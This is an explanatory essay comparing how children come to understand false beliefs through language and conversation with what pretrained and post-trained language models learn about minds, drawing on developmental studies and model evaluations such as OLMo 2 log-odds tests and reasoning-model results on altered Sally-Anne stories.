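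Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining a model on a collection without the classic false belief stories. If it did as well on false belief tests as a model trained with those stories, familiarity with the tests could not be the main reason for its success. It would be hard to decide what to remove, since ordinary fiction is full of characters who don't know that something has changed.

### Whose social life does the text describe?

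Web text exposes a model to far more people than any child meets, but the sample is selective. Olmo 3's developers used software to identify each page's language and kept only pages with English text. They also removed spam, adult content, very short pages and duplicates. This left 9.7 billion of the original 252.6 billion documents, or about one in 26.

An English-only collection contains little writing by people who don't use English online. Limiting the collection to English may also change which mental states the text describes. *She Thinks in English, But She Wants in Mandarin* compared how 30 bilingual mothers in Singapore spoke to their toddlers in English and Mandarin. They produced almost the same number of utterances in each language (5,868 in English and 5,857 in Mandarin), but talked more about thinking in English and more about wanting in Mandarin. The sample is small, and speech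 to toddlers is very different from web text, but the comparison shows that the same people can talk about minds differently in different languages.

Quality filters change the sample further. Wettig and colleagues also sorted their pages by topic, and 4.8% of the text was mainly about family, friends, relationships or community. The FineWeb-Edu filter reduced this to 1.3% and raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%. The DCLM filter reduced the share about social life only slightly, to 4.4%. A developer who wants a model to do well on school subjects may therefore unintentionally remove much of the writing about everyday relationships.

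It is harder to tell which countries and age groups the writers of these pages come from, because the software that sorts the pages labels their language, topic and quality, but not who wrote them. People who cannot read or have no internet access clearly write very little of the web, and small children write none of it. When toddlers appear in the text, an adult is usually describing them. The Mozambican families in Taumoepeau's review speak to children largely in instructions, and the web probably contains few transcripts of that speech.

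A child may hear only a dozen people, who all speak the same language and live in much the same way, so she learns little about how families elsewhere talk. But she sees whole episodes. If her brother hides a toy while their mother is out, she sees who was in the room, what happened when their mother came back and who was cross about it, and she sees the same people again the next day. A model's training text comes from millions of strangers, mostly in fragments that someone chose to write down. It also includes very little of how people speak to a two-year-old. Even if Olmo 3's training text had included all 6.5 million words that Montag and colleagues counted, they would have made up about two tokens in every million.

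## What do children learn by taking part in conversation?

Researchers test whether children learn more from taking part in conversation than from only hearing language. They compare children who hear much the same language, some with a partner who responds to them and some without.

### Live speakers and recordings

Young babies can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at this for languages they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse the decline in American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes. The babies came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys, using the babies' names and often looking them in the eye. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

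The researchers then played one Mandarin syllable repeatedly and trained the babies to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one. A baby who turned at the right moment saw a mechanical toy, such as a bear beating a drum. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The 10 babies who completed the Mandarin sessions averaged 65.7%, compared with 56.7% for the 11 in the control group. The Mandarin group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

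Fifteen other American babies watched video recordings of the same Mandarin speakers for the same amount of time, and 13 more heard only the audio. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, even though the recordings contained about 50% more syllables than the live sessions.

It is less clear why the live speakers helped. The babies paid more attention to live Mandarin, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Attention may not be the whole explanation, because the video group paid much more attention than the sound-only group but learned no more. The live sessions were hardly conversations, since the speakers used set books and toys with up to three babies at a time, and nine-month-olds can't answer in words. The groups were also small, and a third of the babies who started the live sessions did not finish the study.

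Video chat lets researchers test whether children learn from a screen when the person on it responds to them. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes an experiment published in 2014 by Sarah Roseberry and two colleagues, who taught children aged 24 to 30 months invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. Some children met the experimenter in person and some over video chat. Others watched a recording of her chatting with a different child, so her pauses and replies fitted that child's behavior. Children learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from the recording.

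Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, got a different result with 176 toddlers. A speaker placed one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a see-through bin, then looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" To learn the word, a child had to use the speaker's gaze and ignore the object in plain view. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and in both settings she either responded to the child or talked and smiled at set times, whatever the child did.

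Children of about 24 months learned the word only from a responsive speaker in the room. Those of about 30 months learned it from any speaker in the room, responsive or not. Neither group learned it from a speaker on the screen, even one who responded.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain this. The verb study tested children on a screen, while Troseth and colleagues handed them real objects, so their toddlers had to apply a word from the screen to something in the room. The verb study also began with the experimenter playing with the child. In earlier research that Troseth and colleagues describe, two-year-olds who first interacted with a woman on live video for five minutes used her directions to find a hidden toy. Toddlers may need to learn that a person on a screen can be talking to them. The children in the 2018 study had little chance to learn this at home, because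 the researchers collected their data before video chat was common.

Older children seem to need responses less. In *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading*, 

the researchers found that children gained as much from a recorded reader who only appeared to interact with them as from a real one, on screen or in person. None of these experiments tested what the children understood about other people. They concern sounds and words, and suggest that a responsive partner matters most in the first two years or so.

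### Back-and-forth at home

Outside the laboratory, researchers count conversational turns. In a 2021 study, Seamus Donnelly and Evan Kidd made day-long recordings of 122 children every three months from 9 to 24 months of age. Children who took more turns gained vocabulary faster, even after the researchers allowed for the number of adult words around them. Children with larger vocabularies also went on to take more turns. The software used in the study counts a turn whenever an adult and a child make sounds within a few seconds of each other, so some of these turns were probably coincidences.

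An experiment can show more about cause. ACAMH's *Parents should keep talking to boost infant language development* summarises a randomised trial by Michelle McGillion and colleagues with 142 babies aged 11 months. Some caregivers watched a video about "contingent talk", or talking about whatever the baby is attending to, and practised it for 15 minutes a day for a month. The others learned about dental health. Among poorer families, caregivers who had practised contingent talk reported that their children said more words at 15 and 18 months, but the effect had disappeared by 24 months. These caregivers may also have noticed or reported more words because they knew they had taken part in language training.

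Adults' responses also affect how much babies practise making speech sounds. *Goo goo ga ga is more than just baby talk* (Adkins, 2026) reports on a review of decades of research, which found that babies make more sounds, and more speech-like ones, when adults answer their noises immediately, especially by imitating them. Recorded speech can't encourage babies in this way because it doesn't respond to the sounds they make.

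### Learning from speech addressed to others

Some evidence suggests that toddlers learn words mainly from speech addressed to them, rather than from speech they overhear. *Talking Directly to Toddlers Strengthens Their Language Skills*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald made day-long recordings of 29 children aged 19 months from low-income Latino families. One child heard more than 12,000 words of child-directed speech in a day, and another heard only 670. Toddlers who heard more child-directed speech knew more words at 24 months, but the amount of speech they overheard was not linked to their vocabulary.

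Yet toddlers can learn words by overhearing them in laboratory experiments. *Lexical Complexity of Child-Directed and Overheard Speech* considers a possible explanation, that children attend most to speech at a level of difficulty they can manage. A two-year-old can follow very little of an adult conversation about a mortgage, whereas in a laboratory the child overhears a short, clear sentence about an interesting object. Overheard speech may therefore become more useful as the child's language improves. Toddlers may also fail to learn an overheard word if the speakers are not attending to the same thing.

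The strongest evidence that children can learn a language with very little child-directed speech comes from communities where adults seldom address them. *Cross linguistic examination of young childrens everyday language experiences* cites research that found that the share of speech directed to children before age three differed almost tenfold between Chicago and a Yucatec Mayan community in Mexico. Tsimane' children in Bolivia learn Tsimane', although recent estimates of the child-directed speech they hear go as low as about half a minute an hour. At 150 words a minute, that would be roughly 900 words a day, or 1.6 million by the age of five, about a twentieth of the 34 million in Frank's calculation for an average child.

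Child-directed speech can still matter in such places. In the Yucatec community, Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow found that how much adults said to toddlers predicted the toddlers' later vocabulary, while overheard speech did not. These results are compatible because speech addressed to a child may speed up early vocabulary without being the only way to become fluent.

Counts of adult speech also leave out other children, who are one of the main sources of language in many communities. Schick, Daum and Stoll (2025), in *Input to the Language Learning Infant*, tested infants in the Peruvian Amazon and in Switzerland. Both groups paid more attention to children talking to each other than to adults talking to each other. The Swiss infants paid as much attention to children's speech as to adults' child-directed speech, and the two kinds of speech share features of sound and structure.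 The study measured attention rather than learning, but *Beyond adult speech* cites evidence that overheard speech from other children predicts what a child says better than either overheard speech from adults or speech addressed to the child.

Children may also learn some things better by overhearing speech than by being addressed. A toddler who is called "you" all day could reasonably take it for her name, but if she listens to her mother and older brother talk, she hears them use it for each other. *Beyond adult speech* mentions research suggesting that later-born children learn pronouns faster for this reason.

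The Tsimane' case makes it harder to argue that learners must be spoken to directly. This matters for language models, which during pretraining learn only from language addressed to others. But the case doesn't show that learning from text alone is enough, since Tsimane' children can still join in the speakers' activities and make demands of them when they aren't being spoken to.

Caroline Rowland and colleagues published a framework in 2025 that centres on this wider kind of participation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), they think children learn language faster than AI because of how they learn, rather than how much information they receive. Children combine evidence from several senses, and they also change what evidence they get, since each new skill creates further chances to learn. A baby who has just learned to crawl can reach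 a new toy, and one who has learned to point can get someone to name it.

The framework can accommodate both the babies who learned nothing from recordings and the children who learn a language with little speech addressed to them, which makes it hard to test as a whole. Finding out which of these activities a child could do without would be more informative. The institute's comparison, that a human would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate, also needs a date, because language models' training data has grown. At Frank's average rate, 92,000 years of speech comes to about 620 billion words, which is much closer to GPT-3's training data than to the trillions of words used to train recent models.

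### Talk about thoughts and feelings

Language could help a child understand other minds in several ways. Vocabulary provides words for mental states, such as "think" and "want". Grammar provides sentences such as "she thinks it's raining", which can be true even when it isn't raining. Conversation exposes the child to people whose knowledge and desires differ from the child's own. These usually develop together, so researchers find it hard to separate their effects.

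In a 1996 study, Jane Brown, Nancy Donelan-McCall and Judy Dunn examined preschool children's conversations with their mothers, siblings and friends. The children talked about mental states more with siblings and friends than with their mothers, and those who did this more tended to do better on false belief tasks. A mother can often guess what her child means, but a child playing with another four-year-old may have to explain that the banana is a telephone, and the other child may disagree. The study supports the idea that conversation helps children understand minds, though children who already understand minds better may simply be better at playing with others.

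Studies that follow children over time can check whether mothers' talk about mental states comes before their children's understanding of them. El Mouslih, Hodgins and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech*, review one in which mothers described pictures to their children, who were between two and four years old. Children whose mothers used more mental-state words later did better on a false belief task, even after the researchers allowed for the children's age, language and earlier scores. Children's earlier scores did not predict how much their mothers later talked about mental states, so the mothers were probably not just responding to a child who already understood. In other research, children who took part in more family discussion of feelings and causes at 33 months understood other minds better at 40 months.

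These findings support a role for mental-state words heard in conversation, but they don't show whether the talk caused the understanding. A mother who is good at thinking about minds may pass on genes as well as words, and the genes might benefit the child only later.

In 2007 Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack pooled 104 studies of language and false belief, with nearly 9,000 children. El Mouslih and colleagues report that language ability accounted for 18% of the variation in false belief scores, and 10% after taking age into account. These correspond to correlations of about 0.42 and 0.32. The share varied with the language skill that researchers measured:

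| Language skill | Variation in false belief scores it accounted for |
|---|---|
| Memory for complements | 44% |
| Syntax (grammar) | 29% |
| Semantics (meaning) | 23% |

A complement here is a sentence inside another sentence, such as "it's raining" in "she thinks it's raining". To test memory for complements, an experimenter might tell a child that a woman said she had found a monster but had really found a dog, then ask what the woman *said* she found. This is much like a false belief task, because the child must set aside what is true and report what someone got wrong. Some of the correlation may come from that similarity, so the 44% may be weaker support for grammar than it looks.

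Better evidence for the role of grammar comes from a study, described by El Mouslih and colleagues, that tested three- to five-year-olds four times over a year. A child's mastery of complements predicted later success with false beliefs, but not the reverse.

Training studies go further by changing what children hear. In 2003 Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg randomly assigned 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and complements to practise complements, false beliefs or relative clauses, such as "the girl who is jumping". The complement training used sentences about what someone said and avoided verbs such as "think", but the children who received it still improved on tests of theory of mind. Children who practised false beliefs also improved on these tests, but their grammar did not improve. Practising relative clauses did not help with theory of mind, which suggests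 that the benefit didn't come from practising complicated sentences in general.

This supports a role for grammar, but the complement training also had the child discuss cases in which a person said something untrue. A child might learn from this that people can be wrong, whichever sentences the adult uses. Children who practised reasoning about false beliefs improved even though their grammar did not, so learning complements cannot be the only way to make progress.

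Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello separated the effects of grammar and conversation in another training study that year. They showed three-year-olds deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. An adult could discuss what the object first looked like and what it turned out to be without using complements. This kind of discussion helped, and so did practice with complements. Taumoepeau notes that the most successful training combined talk about different points of view with explicit mention of mental states. Children who saw the objects with very little talk did not improve.

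Short training may help children who are close to passing the test understand the tester's question, without teaching them a concept they lacked. Children may also learn much of what they know about minds from unplanned disagreements over months or years, which no one has tried to reproduce in a few sessions.

### Do adults teach children to read minds?

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith make a stronger claim for conversation. They argue that people learn to understand minds much as they learn to read print. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for the human brain to have evolved for reading. Children learn to read from people who already can, using abilities that evolved for other purposes. On this view, when parents tell a child that Grandma is cross because she thought they were coming at noon, they are teaching a skill that their own parents taught them. Taumoepeau describes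 the process Heyes and Frith propose as effortful and driven by language.

If adults teach this skill, what children learn first should depend partly on what adults discuss. Some evidence supports this. Children in the United States and Australia usually understand that two people can hold different opinions before they understand that someone who hasn't looked in a box won't know what is in it. Children in China and Iran tend to learn these in the opposite order. American and Australian parents more often encourage children to have their own opinions, while Chinese and Iranian parents put more weight on gaining knowledge from others.

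However, the differences are modest. Children in all these places come to understand both ideas within a few years, usually without lessons, whereas most people who are never taught to read don't learn to. Heyes and Frith could reply that nearly every child is taught about minds, because ordinary conversation contains so much instruction about them. Testing that reply requires studying people who grew up with company but without much conversation.

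### Deaf people who encountered language late

Some deaf people have had this experience. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom do not know a sign language when the child is born, so these children can miss much of the talk even in an affectionate and busy family. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently are a useful comparison, because they are equally deaf but have full access to language from birth.

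In a 2007 study, Brenda Schick, Peter de Villiers, Jill de Villiers and Robert Hoffmeister tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight. Children with deaf parents did as well on theory of mind tests as hearing children of the same age, but those with hearing parents were substantially behind, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English. This rules out deafness itself as the cause of the delay. The delay also appeared in tests that required very little language, so misunderstanding the instructions can't easily explain it. Vocabulary and an understanding of complements each predicted success separately, which supports roles for both vocabulary and grammar.

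These children were still young and might only have needed more time. In Nicaragua, researchers could study people who had already had more time. Until the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and no common sign language. When new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, the children started to create one. The first pupils grew up with an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger children learned it from them and developed it further, so the younger signers ended up with the richer language.

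Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared these two groups in a 2009 study. They asked signers to describe short videos, to see how often they used signs for mental states, and gave them a false belief task using pictures. The older signers were adults with jobs, friends and many more years of social life than the younger ones. But they produced few signs for mental states and did badly on the false belief task, while the younger signers did better on both. If social experience were enough, the older group should have done better.

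The researchers tested signers again about two years later. Those whose language had developed in the meantime had also improved at understanding false beliefs. Because the same people changed, a lasting disadvantage, such as poorer early schooling, is less likely to explain the first pupils' results. The improvement also suggests that adults can still acquire this understanding when their language catches up.

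Pyers and Senghas measured mental-state vocabulary, so their study directly supports a role for it. But people probably learn such signs by having more and better conversations, so the conversations themselves may also have contributed to the result. The sample was very small, with fewer than 20 signers, because few people have learned a language in its first years of existence.

Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola studied a more extreme case in 2017. Homesigners are deaf people who have not learned any conventional language and communicate with gestures they developed themselves, mostly with their families. Gagne and Coppola tested a handful of Nicaraguan adult homesigners alongside some of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and hearing Spanish speakers with little schooling.

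The homesigners could work out what another person could see and how an object looked from that person's side. They also did as well as the other groups on the outdated-photograph task described earlier. But they did worse than both other groups on false belief tasks, even when the researchers kept language to a minimum. The photograph task makes many of the same demands on memory and reasoning, so the homesigners' difficulty seems to have been with beliefs in particular.

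Most children gain language and social experience together, so a four-year-old has more of both than a three-year-old. The homesigners had dealt with people every day for decades and had watched them search for things, make mistakes and quarrel, but they had no shared language in which anyone could explain why people did these things. Their results are evidence that, without language, being with people and watching them does not reliably lead to an understanding of false belief. The results don't show which part of language matters, because homesigners have limited access to mental-state vocabulary, complex grammar and detailed conversation alike.

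These results also call for caution because some people in the comparison groups failed the false belief tasks, including hearing adults with a lifetime of ordinary conversation. Those adults surely understand that people can be mistaken. Schooling may teach people how to deal with odd questions about picture stories, so the tests may underestimate people who have had little of it. The homesigners still did worse than hearing adults with minimal schooling, but with so few people it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from language.

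### Infants who seem to expect false beliefs

The opposing case starts with infants who have hardly begun to talk. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds a woman hiding a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when the woman reached into the box that now held the toy. They seemed to expect her to search where she falsely believed the toy was.

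If that interpretation is right, children have some understanding of false belief two or three years before they can pass the standard task, and long before they have mastered complements. Baillargeon and others argue that evolution equips infants with a system for reasoning about minds. On their account, three-year-olds fail the standard task because of its other demands, such as having to resist saying where the object really is. Better language would then help children show an understanding they already have, which would explain the correlations with vocabulary and grammar just as well.

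As with older children, a simpler rule about seeing could produce the same result. Infants may just expect people to look for an object where they last saw it, and infants could learn this by watching people.

The findings have also been hard to repeat. Other researchers had tested both young children and adults by tracking where they look in anticipation of what a character will do. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate four of the best-known tests of this kind with the original materials. Only one worked reliably, and it stopped working once they removed features that could also explain the result. People's scores on the four tests were also unrelated, though they should have been related if all four measured the same ability.

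These failures don't directly refute the 2005 experiment, which measured how long infants looked after an event rather than where they looked beforehand. But researchers have had mixed results with that method too. Some of the positive results may reflect a real effect, but they don't establish that infants understand false belief.

Language may play a part even when infants pass false-belief tests. In 2012, Marek Meristo and colleagues showed a cartoon to children aged 17 to 26 months and measured where they looked in anticipation. Hearing children did better than deaf children with hearing parents when the character had a false belief, but the two groups did about equally well when the belief was true. The deaf children had missed a great deal of conversation before they were two. If this result is sound, the early ability depends at least partly on communication. But the study was small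 and used a kind of test that Kulke and colleagues had trouble replicating, so it is also weak evidence.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed, as a compromise, that people have two systems for following what others think. One is fast, appears early and does not need language, but it can track only simple facts, such as where someone last saw an object. The other is slower and more flexible, and develops later with the help of language. This could explain why infants pass some looking tests while adult homesigners fail picture tasks. If the proposal is right, homesigners should do well on the infants' tests, which would be worth checking with a version whose results have replicated.

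Some innate contribution is hard to deny on any of these accounts. A dog in the same house hears much of the same talk and gets plenty of attention, but it never learns to explain people's actions by what they believe. The disagreement is over whether children inherit an idea of belief or only the means to acquire one. The Nicaraguan evidence is a problem for the view that the idea simply matures with age, since the older signers had been adults for years. It is less of a problem for the view that children inherit the idea but need language to use it in deliberate reasoning.

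## What do language models learn about minds from text alone?

The Nicaraguan homesigners had company every day but no shared language. A language model that has only been pretrained is in nearly the opposite position, since it has processed more language than anyone could hear in many lifetimes but has never taken part in a conversation. If such a model can work out where David believes his wine is, then a learner can acquire this ability from text alone, at least if it gets vastly more language than a child does.

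The cleanest evidence of what language models learn about minds from text alone comes from base models, which have had only pretraining. Chatbots have also gone through post-training, so their answers can't settle the question, however good they are.

### Reading an answer from probabilities

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question instead of an answer. Researchers get around this with the log-odds introduced earlier, which compare the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word of the wine story. They then look at how the log-odds change when David sees Marta move the wine. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

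| Version of the story | "garage" | "fridge" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| David is away | 0.40 | 0.10 | $\log_2 4 = 2$ |
| David watches | 0.30 | 0.15 | $\log_2 2 = 1$ |

The log-odds are lower when David watches, so the model is sensitive to what he knows. But they are still above zero in the second version, which counts as the answer "garage", so the model gets that version wrong. A model can therefore score 50% even if it is sensitive to a character's knowledge.

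In 2022, Trott and colleagues looked for this kind of shift across their 192 passages, controlling for the wording of the final sentence and the order of the two locations. Each passage names both locations exactly twice, so favouring the more frequent one doesn't help. The model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was sensitive to what the character knew and got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for people. When the researchers let it produce any word, as they had let people do, it scored 73.4%.

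That version of GPT-3 had also received some training in following instructions. The largest version without this training scored only 60.4%, which is a fairer measure of what a model learns from text alone.

The human score of 82.7% excludes 513 of the 1,156 participants, whom Trott and colleagues dropped for failing to say where the object was at the start and end of the story. If they had kept everyone who named one of the two locations, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Most of the failed answers named neither location, which suggests that these people weren't reading, so 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive adults. But GPT-3 also failed the check on 14% of items, and its score includes them, so only the human score is limited to those who had followed the story.

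### Results from 41 open models

That result came from a single model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In 2026, Trott and colleagues gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models from five families. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character knew, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best score was again 74.5%, and the top performers were 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, including the base model.

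A model can do about as well as the instruction-trained GPT-3 without any post-training. OLMo 2's training text included web pages and, late in pretraining, a collection of written tasks with answers. These tasks probably don't explain the result, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear change in performance during this stage.

The figure of 14 in 41 partly reflects how many small models were in the sample. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, and all seven were sensitive. Their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none was more accurate than the much smaller OLMo 2.

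The researchers checked whether a model's size, the amount of text it trained on, or instruction training predicted its accuracy. Only size did so reliably. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. The amount of text may still matter, but models in one family often train on similar amounts, so five families provide little evidence about its effect. The next section covers studies that follow individual models through training.

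No model fully accounted for the human result. For every model, log-odds combined with what the character knew predicted people's answers better than log-odds alone. The log-odds that best matched people's answers explained only 26% of the variation between passages.

### Why the word "thinks" matters

Both people and most models choose the object's original location more often when a passage ends with what the character "thinks" than when it ends with the character going to get the object, even though the right answer should be the same in both cases.

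One possible explanation is how people ordinarily use the word "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. Otherwise they would say that Alex *knows*. If David has watched Marta put the wine in the fridge, "David thinks the wine is in the" is an odd way to begin a sentence. A reader might reasonably expect it to describe a mistaken belief, but an answer based on that expectation would be scored as wrong on the test.

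Trott and colleagues compared the size of this effect in people and in 41 models. The human effect was at the 49th percentile of the models, but the effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any model. They conclude that language statistics could in principle account for how people respond to "thinks", but not for how strongly they respond to what a character knows. They suggest that a model can learn the first from the words that tend to appear around "thinks", while the second may require it to keep track of a whole situation, including who was in the room when.

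One half of this conclusion is more secure than the other. The models' responses to "thinks" ranged from a very strong effect to a modest one in the opposite direction, so almost any moderate human effect would have fallen within their range. The finding that people exceeded every model on knowledge is more informative, but it applies only to these open models. The researchers deliberately left out the strongest commercial models because the developers disclose too little about how they train them.

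Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same passages and looked at wording and knowledge together. They found that "thinks" helped when the character had a false belief and hurt when the belief was true. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OLMo 2 base models of four sizes, in billions of parameters, at the end of the main stage of pretraining. Each figure comes from 48 passages.

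| Did the character see the move? | Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (false belief) | "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| No (false belief) | "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Yes (true belief) | "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Yes (true belief) | "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

(One sentence in the paper has "thinks" hurting false belief answers. The table and the rest of the paper show the reverse.)

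The 7B model named the object's real location in 94 of 96 "goes to get" passages, whether or not the character knew where it was, much as three-year-olds do. The 13B model had the opposite habit after "thinks", naming the original location in 84 of 96 passages. A test using only false belief stories with "thinks" would have given the 13B model a misleadingly high score of 94%.

A simple calculation separates such habits from real sensitivity:

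$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{\% right when the move is unseen} + \text{\% right when it is seen} - 100$$

A model that always names the original location scores 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and so does one that always names the new location. A perfect model scores 100. Averaged over the two wordings, the four OLMo 2 models score about 3, 15, 28 and 46. People, who are 82.7% accurate overall, score about 65.

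Raw scores can understate the benefit of model size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that larger models do better when a character's belief is false but worse when it is true, which could mean only that they are more likely to name the object's original location. In OLMo 2, larger models did name it more often, but their answers also depended more on what the character had seen.

Small differences between such scores shouldn't carry much weight. The 13B model averages 64% in the table, but Trott and colleagues report 74.5% for the released version, which was among their best performers. The two groups used different saved copies of the model and calculated word probabilities differently.

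### Adding and removing "think"

The crossover might arise because the model represents something about the word "think" that pushes its answers towards the original location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal activity. As a model processes a passage, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of paired passages that differed only in the final sentence, which used "thinks" in one passage and "goes to get" in the other. They then subtracted one passage's activations from the other's to get a "think" vector.

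They then added the vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed a story. They built each vector from the other 11 stories so that it would not contain details of the one being tested. They used the post-trained 7B version of OLMo 2 because the two wordings affected it so differently.

Adding the vector to "goes to get" passages had much the same effect as changing the wording to "thinks". Answers about false beliefs improved and answers about true beliefs got worse. Subtracting the vector did the reverse, both in these passages and in those that already said "thinks". Contrary to this pattern, adding the vector to false belief passages with "thinks" also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model was already near its maximum there and adding more was disruptive.

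This is better evidence than the crossover alone, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the answers changed with it. It is less clear that the vector represents *thinking*, because "thinks the keys are in the" also describes a location, while "goes to get the keys from the" describes an action. The researchers left for later work whether the vector changes answers to factual questions about the story. If adding it made the model more likely to say that the keys *are* in their old place, the vector would have little to do with anyone's beliefs.

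### Stronger models

By 2024, chatbots were already getting standard false belief stories right almost every time, so the limits described above don't apply to all language models. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on five kinds of test. People and all three models had nearly perfect scores on false beliefs, even on stories that the researchers had newly written.

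GPT-4 did worse than people on only one test, which involved recognizing faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't say. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the right answer every time. It could draw the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it. Llama 2 beat people on the original test, apparently because it tended to say that characters didn't know things. The original test therefore underestimated GPT-4's ability and overestimated Llama 2's.

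People can also keep track of beliefs about beliefs. "Marta hopes that David thinks she believes him" contains three mental states, so psychologists call it third-order. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories about matters such as infidelity and rivalry at work, with true-or-false statements of the second to sixth order. GPT-4 got 89% right, and people got 90%.

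These are old models despite the publication date. The researchers collected GPT-4's answers in January 2024 and those of Google's models in February 2023. GPT-4 scored 93% on sixth-order statements, against 82% for people. The researchers claim in their abstract that GPT-4 exceeded people here, but the difference was not significant in their own statistical test, and there were only 14 such statements. People were clearly ahead on fifth-order statements, with 98% against 82%. The human scores come from the majority answer to each statement among more than 29,000 responses, so a typical individual probably did less well.

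One comparison in the study bears on what models learn from text alone. Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and had the same pretraining, but only Flan-PaLM had instruction training. PaLM scored 59% and Flan-PaLM 84% on a test where guessing gives 50%. PaLM may have learned more from text than it could show in a question-and-answer format, a possibility discussed in the later section on post-training.

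More recent models do better still on the basic task. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave close to 100% to the container where the character had reason to believe the object was, and 0% to the one where it really was. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the correct answer only 12–35% and spread the rest over the other containers.

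GPT-5's answers also show that it wasn't using the shortcut described earlier, that people who didn't see what happened will get it wrong. A model using that rule would have split its answers among the several wrong containers, as young children do.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Developers train such models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. All four gave perfect answers to stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, and to simple stories modelled on Sally and Anne. On questions about what one character thought another believed, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake. Because those stories are famous, the researchers also wrote new variations on them.

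Almost every model failed when the story was changed so that the container was transparent or the object was *on* something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he doesn't need to look where he left it. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Of the four models, only GPT-5 earned any marks on these stories, and it earned only half marks on those with transparent containers.

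Claude seems to have recognised a familiar kind of story and given its usual answer. A person might do the same. When Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people similar altered stories, the participants failed half of them. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble picturing the scene. One could check by asking the model whether Adu can see the flower as he walks in. If it answers yes and still predicts that he will go to the chest, the problem is connecting what he sees with what he believes. Developers have since released stronger models, so these failures may not last.

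True belief stories may be a more revealing check. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 from reworded Sally and Anne-style stories. The last column applies the sensitivity calculation above.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 37 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 36 |
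| o3-mini (high effort) | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |

OpenAI's o1-preview got every false belief question right but got nearly two-thirds of the true belief questions wrong. The crossover in the small OLMo 2 models therefore also appears in much stronger ones. The reasoning models were more sensitive to belief than GPT-4o, but by far less than their false belief scores suggest. A high score on false belief stories means little without the score on true belief stories, in which the character saw everything that happened.

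### Inside the models

If models track beliefs in a general way, the same mechanism should help with other tasks that depend on what people know. One such task is pragmatics, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. "It's cold in here" can be a request to turn on the heater, but not if the speaker knows the heater is broken. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave GPT-3 six kinds of test in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. GPT-3 matched people on several, but made systematic errors where understanding a remark depended on what the speaker knew. In that model at least, success with beliefs did not carry over reliably to conversation.

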